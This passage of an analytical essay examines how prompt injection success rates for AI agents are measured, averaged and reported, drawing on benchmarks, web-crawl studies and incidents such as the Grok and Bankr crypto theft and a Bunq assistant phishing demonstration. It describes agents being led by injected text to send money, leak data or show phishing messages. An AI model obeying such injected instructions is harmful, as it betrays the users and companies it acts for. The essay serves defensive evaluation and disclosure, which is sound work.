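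The 18 scenarios with text-based tools covered shops, health care, finance, home automation and software development. The paper gives no separate rate for any of these. Participants tried, for example, to make agents post a one-star review instead of a five-star one, cancel a patient's consultation, attach a company's financial statement to a calendar invitation, and open a garage door. Each success counted equally toward the same total.

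An earlier Gray Swan competition, the source of the ART benchmark, did produce rates by type of harm. Towards AI reports them as follows:

| Attacker's aim | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Breach confidentiality | 17.1% |
| Make the agent take a prohibited action | 15.9% |
| Obtain prohibited information | 8.9% |
| Give the agent a conflicting objective | 7.0% |

Attacks on private data and attempts to trigger prohibited actions, which include unauthorized financial transactions, succeeded about twice as often as the other two kinds of attack. This fits the pattern in ChatGPT agent's results. The evidence is weaker than the difference suggests, because some of the attacks came directly from the user and the models date from 2025.

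Combining direct and indirect attacks in one test can greatly change the attack success rate. The Decoder reported a 63% rate for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts on the ART benchmark, which included both kinds. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after the same number of attempts, on 19 scenarios that contain only indirect injection. Gray Swan and Anthropic had also corrected some grading errors, but removing the direct attacks probably explains most of the gap.

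Some published figures by type of harm are shares of successful attacks, not failure rates. SecurityInfoWatch's *Straiker Report Highlights Security Risks Across Enterprise AI Agents* summarises tests by Straiker, which sells protection for agents. Of the successful attacks on office assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, 91% ended in data leaving without the user's knowledge. Of those on coding agents, 36% let the attacker run code on the developer's machine. If testers try 90 data thefts and 10 payments and all of them succeed, data theft will account for 90% of the successes, although the agent's failure rate is 100% for both.

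### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark released in November 2026, tests only attacks with serious consequences. PromptArmor started from GDPval, a set of professional tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It then added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. The attacker tries to steal data, take control of a system or install ransomware. PromptArmor uses deterministic checks to determine whether the attack succeeded.

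Across the first 21 models, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. The average again hides a very wide range:

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 0.2% to 4.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 1.4% to 7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.8% to 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 26.6% to 40.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.4% to 95.4% |

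The order of the top three models, Argon, Astra and Opus 5, is uncertain because the intervals of neighbouring models overlap, but the gap between these three and GPT-5.6 Sol is clear.

Opus 5 did much worse on PromptArmor's test than on Gray Swan's IPI benchmark, where attackers beat it 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Either PromptArmor's longer tasks or its newer attacks could explain the difference, as the IPI attacks were older than Opus 5. The results don't show that the true rate is 10% for serious business tasks and 2% for easier ones, because the IPI attacks also aimed at irreversible harm.

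PromptArmor also has a good commercial reason to keep the attacks that work and drop the ones that don't. It sells services that help companies assess the security of AI products, and it presents high attack success rates as a strength of its benchmark. This incentive makes FrontierBreach more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often ordinary attacks succeed.

PromptArmor also compares industries and attackers' objectives, which a hospital or a bank would find useful, but each comparison can contain only a few cases. The leaderboard's rates are all consistent with a total of 210 cases per model, which would be about 23 per industry if they were spread evenly over nine industries. Two successful attacks in 23 cases give a rate of 9%, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 28%, so one or two cases could make a model look twice as safe in one industry as in another.

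The number of distinct tasks may be smaller still. PromptArmor labels its results "k=5". If that means five runs of each of 42 tasks, each industry would have only four or five tasks, and the published intervals would be too narrow because runs of the same task tend to have similar results. Averaging over 21 models gives a steadier estimate for those tasks but adds no new ones.

### Why small categories need intervals

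High-risk cases are usually a small part of a general test, so their rates are the least certain. In the invented example, the overall attack success rate of 1.95% has a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 2.7%. The 20% rate for payments, from 100 tests, has an interval of about 13% to 29%. With two failures in only ten payment tests, the rate would still be 20%, but the interval would run from about 3% to 56%, which is too wide to be much help in deciding whether to connect a bank account.

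Rerunning the same few cases does little to reduce the real uncertainty. *Poisoned into Action* (2026), a study of attacks on automated business decisions, used 20 tasks built from two templates and collected three new responses to each. The paper notes that the extra responses are not independent workflows, so its intervals do not support claims about other families of attack. It also advises against combining results for its different kinds of attacker into one rate.

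*GitInject* (2026) tested attacks on agents that process code changes on GitHub, including attacks that steal the agents' credentials. Each attack ran five times against each model, and every combination of attack and model succeeded either all five times or never. An average is misleading for such results. A 50% attack success rate would mean that half the combinations succeed every time and the other half never do, so a company that runs one workflow on one model could not use it to estimate its own risk.

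Even a failure rate for one specific harm is an average over circumstances. *CARI* (2026) tested three attacks on coding agents, including one that steals an API key (a password that programs use), by delivering identical text through three different parts of the developer's workflow. The agent read the text every time, and the model, task and goal stayed the same, yet the success rate varied widely between the three contexts in 15 trials each. Testing key theft in only one place therefore does not show how often it would succeed elsewhere.

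*INFUSE* (2026) publishes a separate attack success rate for each task, based on 26,220 attacks on 19 models without defences, and marks the tasks where the rate reaches 40%. It averages the results within each model, then weights all models equally so that those with more runs do not count for more. However, the number of models per task ranges from 12 to 19, and some tasks are compatible with more of the attacks than others, so part of the difference between two tasks may come from which models and attacks were used to test each one.

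A developer can avoid the worst of these problems by testing high-risk actions separately. If payments made up 5% of a general test, the developer would need 6,000 scenarios to include the roughly 300 payments required to show a failure rate below 1%. It takes far less work to write only the 300 payment scenarios and publish their failure rate on its own line.

### Where public rates are missing

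Public research on prompt injection in finance includes simulated banking tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Narisetty and colleagues, and StakeBench's tests of online shopping. But little of it covers the agents people now use.

Taktile (2026), which sells decision software to financial firms, has built a prompt injection benchmark for finance. It includes honest businesses whose details a crude filter might flag, such as a plastics company called Injection Molding Specialists. This is a sensible addition, because a defence that rejects honest applicants causes them losses.

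The closest thing to a dedicated test for health care also comes from a vendor. Alice, a security company, tests models on enterprise scenarios in health care, finance and technology, where the attackers' aims include fraud and data theft. It runs each scenario three times per model and counts the scenario as a failure if the model fails in any run. Eight language models score each run from 0 to 10. These scores could in principle distinguish serious failures from trivial ones, but combining them into a failure rate removes that information.

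The system cards for ChatGPT agent, Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra give no separate injection failure rate for payments, medical records or legal work. The IPI benchmark comes closest, because all 28 of its scenarios involve irreversible harm, so minor cases don't dilute the average. But it combines stolen data, destroyed files and lost money in one figure. Even if a third of its scenarios involved money, there would be only nine or ten of them, and an agent that resisted every attack in ten scenarios could still have a true failure rate of about 26%.

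## From an attack rate to the risk of using an agent

Even an exact failure rate would not tell a company how much it stands to lose by using an agent. The expected loss over a year depends on how many injections the agent reads, how often they succeed, and what each success costs:

expected loss = injections read × success rate × cost per success

A test measures only how often injections succeed. Because the tester plants them, the results don't show how often the agent would encounter one in ordinary use. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes automated attacks that revise a text until it works. These attacks can measure only how easily a system can be manipulated, although the title refers to risk.

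A developer's claim that its agent blocks 99% of attacks can be true for customers who face very different risks. Suppose a large company's agents read a million documents a day, and one in 100,000 contains an injection. The agents then read 10 injections a day, or 3,650 a year, and about 36 of these succeed. If one document in 10,000 contained an injection, about 365 would succeed each year. A small firm using the same agent to read 1,000 documents a day could expect one compromise every 27 years at the lower injection rate.

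The expected loss has to be calculated separately for each type of harm and then added up. The invented email and payments agent failed in 20% of payment tests and 1% of the others, for an average of 1.95%. Suppose it reads the same 3,650 injections a year, and that 5% of them aim at a payment worth $10,000 while the rest do $20 of damage each when they succeed. The expected loss is about $366,000 a year with the separate rates, but only about $37,000 if the average rate is applied to every injection.

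### How many injections are on the web

The best public estimate of exposure comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

This is a lower bound because a phrase search misses any attack that uses unfamiliar wording, the archive contains little content that requires a login, and a malicious site can show its injection to AI agents and hide it from other visitors.

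The estimate is close to the one in 100,000 in the invented example, but most of these injections would do a company little harm. Khodayari and colleagues added more cases from two other search services, bringing the total to 15,387. Over half of them try to disrupt the model, usually by making it produce nonsense. Thousands more come from site owners who want to keep AI systems away from their content or to expose automated visitors. Only 13, on ten pages, try to extract secrets or a system prompt. Even if all ten pages had been in Common Crawl, an agent that read a million random pages a day would reach one of them about every four months. If 1% of these injections succeeded, it would leak something about once in 33 years.

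Agents don't read pages at random, though. The injections in the crawl were on only 285 of 24.8 million hosts. They were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites, but job-listing and shopping sites had higher rates, even among popular sites. An agent that screens job advertisements may therefore encounter far more injections than one that summarises the news.

The researchers also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. Commercial closed models followed the injection in 0.6% of runs and small open models in 4.2%. The models had no tools, so these rates don't measure how often an injection would have led to a harmful action.

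Google published its own study of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to promote a business, or attempts to keep agents off a site. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had already published.

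The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the number would triple in a year, but three months is a short period from which to project a trend. Google gives no count, so the study does not show how common malicious injections were in either month. Google also left most social media for a later study.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published the same week by the security company Forcepoint, describes ten injections that the company's researchers found on live sites. One tells an agent with payment access to send $5,000, another routes a donation to the attacker, and a third tells a coding agent to delete files. Sewani does not report any victims. He infers from wording shared across several sites that the attackers have organised tools, but copying would explain it just as well. In the larger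 crawl, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common one is only a request for random numbers. Sewani classes another injection as theft of an access key, but it also tells the AI not to reveal a "flag", the usual term for the hidden answer in a hacking exercise. It may be a puzzle whose author wanted to stop people from solving it with AI.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered both reports, notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. A month earlier, *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, had described a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get it past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a reviewer in actual use.

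By July the attacks were closer to ordinary fraud. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler had found two live campaigns whose operators pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would find them. One page posed as software documentation and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler tried it on its own test agent with 26 different models, and four of them (15%) paid. This shows that a crude payment scam on a public page can work on some models, but the 15% is a share of models in one scenario, so it cannot go into the formula as a success rate per attack.

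### Attacks aimed at one victim

Web crawls cannot measure how often attackers target a particular company, because they will probably use email, shared files or calendar invitations. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes criminals advertising tools, from about $150 a month, that generate all three with injections inside. Proofpoint, a security company, had not yet seen such attacks regularly or on a large scale. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) dates these findings to July and repeats, in November, that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation.

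An attacker can reach a chosen victim for almost no money. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of the assistant in the app of Bunq, a European digital bank. Anyone who knows a customer's account number can send them money with a short description attached. The researchers sent €0.02 with an injection in the description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then present a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. A customer's exposure could therefore be zero until someone chose to send them such a payment. The test was a demonstration by a company that sells protection for agents, and the company reports no losses.

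The clearest confirmed loss also came from an attack on a chosen target. Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing instructions to a bot, and it creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2026 an attacker used a public post to get Grok to write a reply that Bankr's bot treated as an order. The bot used its authority over Grok's wallet to send the attacker tokens worth about $200,000. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, Bankr's developer said that 80% of the money had come back. The attack on Grok was direct, since the attacker wrote to it, while the attack on Bankr's bot was indirect, since the order reached it through Grok's reply.

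Later that month Bankr confirmed that an attacker had got into 14 wallets, and promised to refund the owners. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* puts the loss at $170,000 or more, while Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* reports $440,000 in wallets linked to the attacker. The cause is also uncertain. The founder of the security firm SlowMist blamed prompt injection through the same link between Grok and Bankr, but one victim suspected that the attacker got the wallets' private keys some other way.

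Two incidents at one cryptocurrency service are too few to estimate how often companies lose money to prompt injection. The true number of incidents could be much higher, because some victims never notice and others don't disclose the loss. Cryptocurrency thefts are unusually visible because the transfers are public.

A targeted attacker can change the result of the invented example with very few documents. Suppose the attacker sends the company one injected email every day for a year. This raises the number of injections by only a tenth, from 3,650 to 4,015. If the attacker has practised on the same product and succeeds 20% of the time, the emails add 73 compromises to the original 36. The company would surely notice before the 73rd, but the first would come on the fifth day, on average.

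An injection in a shared document may compromise many agents at once. Suppose an attacker gets an injection into a staff handbook, and the agents of 2,000 employees each read it once. At a 1% success rate, the expected number of compromises is 20. If the outcomes are independent, some agents are almost certain to follow the instruction. But all the agents run the same model on the same text, so they could easily succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that the attacker controls all 2,000 agents. The expected number is still 20, but a company might survive 20 compromises and not 2,000, so it should also estimate the worst plausible outcome.

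### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector is much harder to use when attacks are rare. Suppose the company adds one that catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. On an average day it catches 9.9 of the 10 injections and raises about 10,000 false alarms on the other 999,990 documents, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If each alarm took one minute to check, the company would need 21 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

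In general, if a share π of documents contain injections, and the detector flags a share d of those and a share f of the clean ones, the share of alarms that are real is:

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

When π is tiny, this share depends mostly on f. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch one more injection every ten days but would not reduce the 10,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one clean document in 100,000.

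Existing detectors are far from that level, at least on test sets. At the false-alarm rate in OpenAI's test, its monitor for Operator would raise about 3,400 false alarms per million harmless screens. The test screens may have been harder to classify than average, since testers often include harmless examples that resemble attacks.

In the crawl by Khodayari and colleagues, for example, the phrase search wrongly flagged fewer than one page in 100,000, yet more than half of the pages it flagged contained no injection. Many of the false matches were tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Google and Sewani describe the same problem. Unit 42's report opens with a notice to AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in the report. A filter that looks for instructions addressed to AI would probably flag that notice.

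The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. If it withholds every flagged document, 10,000 documents a day will be missing from people's work. If it asks the user, approval fatigue will soon set in. A company can avoid much of this by checking only documents that lead to a risky action, such as a payment or an outgoing message. If one document in 1,000 does, the detector runs 1,000 times a day and raises about ten false alarms. This arrangement would miss an injection that does its damage through the agent's written answer.

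### What to publish with a blocked-attack rate

A buyer can estimate the number of documents their agents read and the cost of a wrong payment. For the success rate they usually depend on the developer, and they can use the developer's figure only if it comes with the following information:

- The product version, test date and surface. An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored Grok's replies, but according to The Insider its developers had not carried this protection over to the version that lost the money. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is not the kind of problem you "solve" and move on from, so an undated rate may describe a product that no longer exists.
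- Which safeguards were on. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, got a 100% success rate against a summariser with no protection. That result doesn't apply to a product with a filter, and a result with every safeguard on doesn't apply to a customer who has switched one off.
- Who the attackers were, what they knew, and how many attempts they had. Fixed attacks can fail every time against a defence that an adaptive attacker often beats.
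- The unit and the sample size. Without them, nobody can tell whether "1%" means one attempt in 100 or one scenario in 100.
- A confidence interval, calculated over separate scenarios. Repeated runs of the same scenario make an interval look narrower than it should be.
- Results for each serious type of harm. In the example above, the average alone hid nine-tenths of the expected loss.
- Utility and false alarms. An agent that refuses to open any email blocks every attack.
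- Who wrote the attacks, ran the test and paid for it. A developer gains from a low success rate, and a company that sells protection gains from a high one.

Suppose a developer advertises that its email agent "blocks 99% of prompt injections". With invented numbers, a complete version of the claim might read:

> In October 2026, an outside firm tested version 4.2 of our email and payments agent with its default safeguards on. We paid the firm but did not see its scenarios beforehand. The firm's attackers knew our defences, saw the result of each attempt and could revise their text. They made ten attempts on each of 300 scenarios, and 30 of the 3,000 attempts succeeded (1%). At least one attempt succeeded in 18 scenarios (6%, 95% interval 4% to 9%). The 18 were 8 of the 50 payment scenarios (16%, interval 8% to 29%), 6 of the 50 involving private data (12%, interval 6% to 24%) and 4 of the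 200 involving minor harm (2%, interval 1% to 5%). With the safeguards on, the agent completed 81% of ordinary tasks, down from 84%, and flagged 20 of 10,000 clean documents.

The original claim is still true, since the agent blocked 99% of attempts. But a company can now see that someone with ten attempts might redirect a payment in about one scenario in six, and could decide to use the agent only for email. The company can also calculate that a million documents a day would produce about 2,000 false alarms.

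The developer cannot supply the exposure figure, because it depends on the customer's mail and files. The customer could estimate it by running the detector for a day and checking every alarm by hand, much as the crawl researchers did. Checking 2,000 false alarms at a minute each would take about 33 hours. The estimate would be a minimum, since it would leave out any attacks the detector missed, and the customer could not use it to predict when someone will target the company specifically.

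### What official bodies ask for

Official guidance supports several items on this list in general terms. In its 2025 article on agent hijacking, CAISI recommends that testers adapt their attacks to the system, look at results for individual tasks as well as the overall rate, and allow for repeated attempts. In a broader January 2026 draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, CAISI's parent agency, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks testers to quantify uncertainty and share enough detail for others to interpret the results. This guidance is voluntary.

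The UK AI Security Institute tests models, but it is not a regulator and cannot make a developer publish anything.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a reporting duty. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For their most capable models, they must give the EU's AI Office a report that includes their evaluations. They also agree to publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. The code does not set a format for prompt injection results, so a developer could follow it and still advertise "99% blocked" to customers with no further detail.

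### Whether detailed reporting helps attackers

The strongest objection to fuller reporting is that results broken down by type of harm help attackers. A table that gives 2% for minor harm and 16% for payments shows them where to concentrate. Naming the version and the active safeguards also helps them build a copy to practise on. The developer may need months to fix a weakness that readers can exploit on the day of publication.

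This is partly right, and developers should withhold working attacks and details of unfixed flaws until the flaws are fixed. The EU code similarly lets signatories leave out of the public summary any details that would weaken their protections.

The rates themselves are much less useful to an attacker. A thief wants to reach the payments whatever the rates are, and can test attacks on their own subscription. A hospital or a small business usually has neither the skill nor the time to do this, so if the rates aren't published, it has to decide which permissions to grant without knowing where the agent is weak. Withholding the rates therefore keeps more information from customers than from serious attackers. It may slow down amateurs, who could waste attempts on well-defended tasks.

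A developer worried about the 16% can also require a person to approve every payment until the rate falls, and publish the rate together with that restriction.
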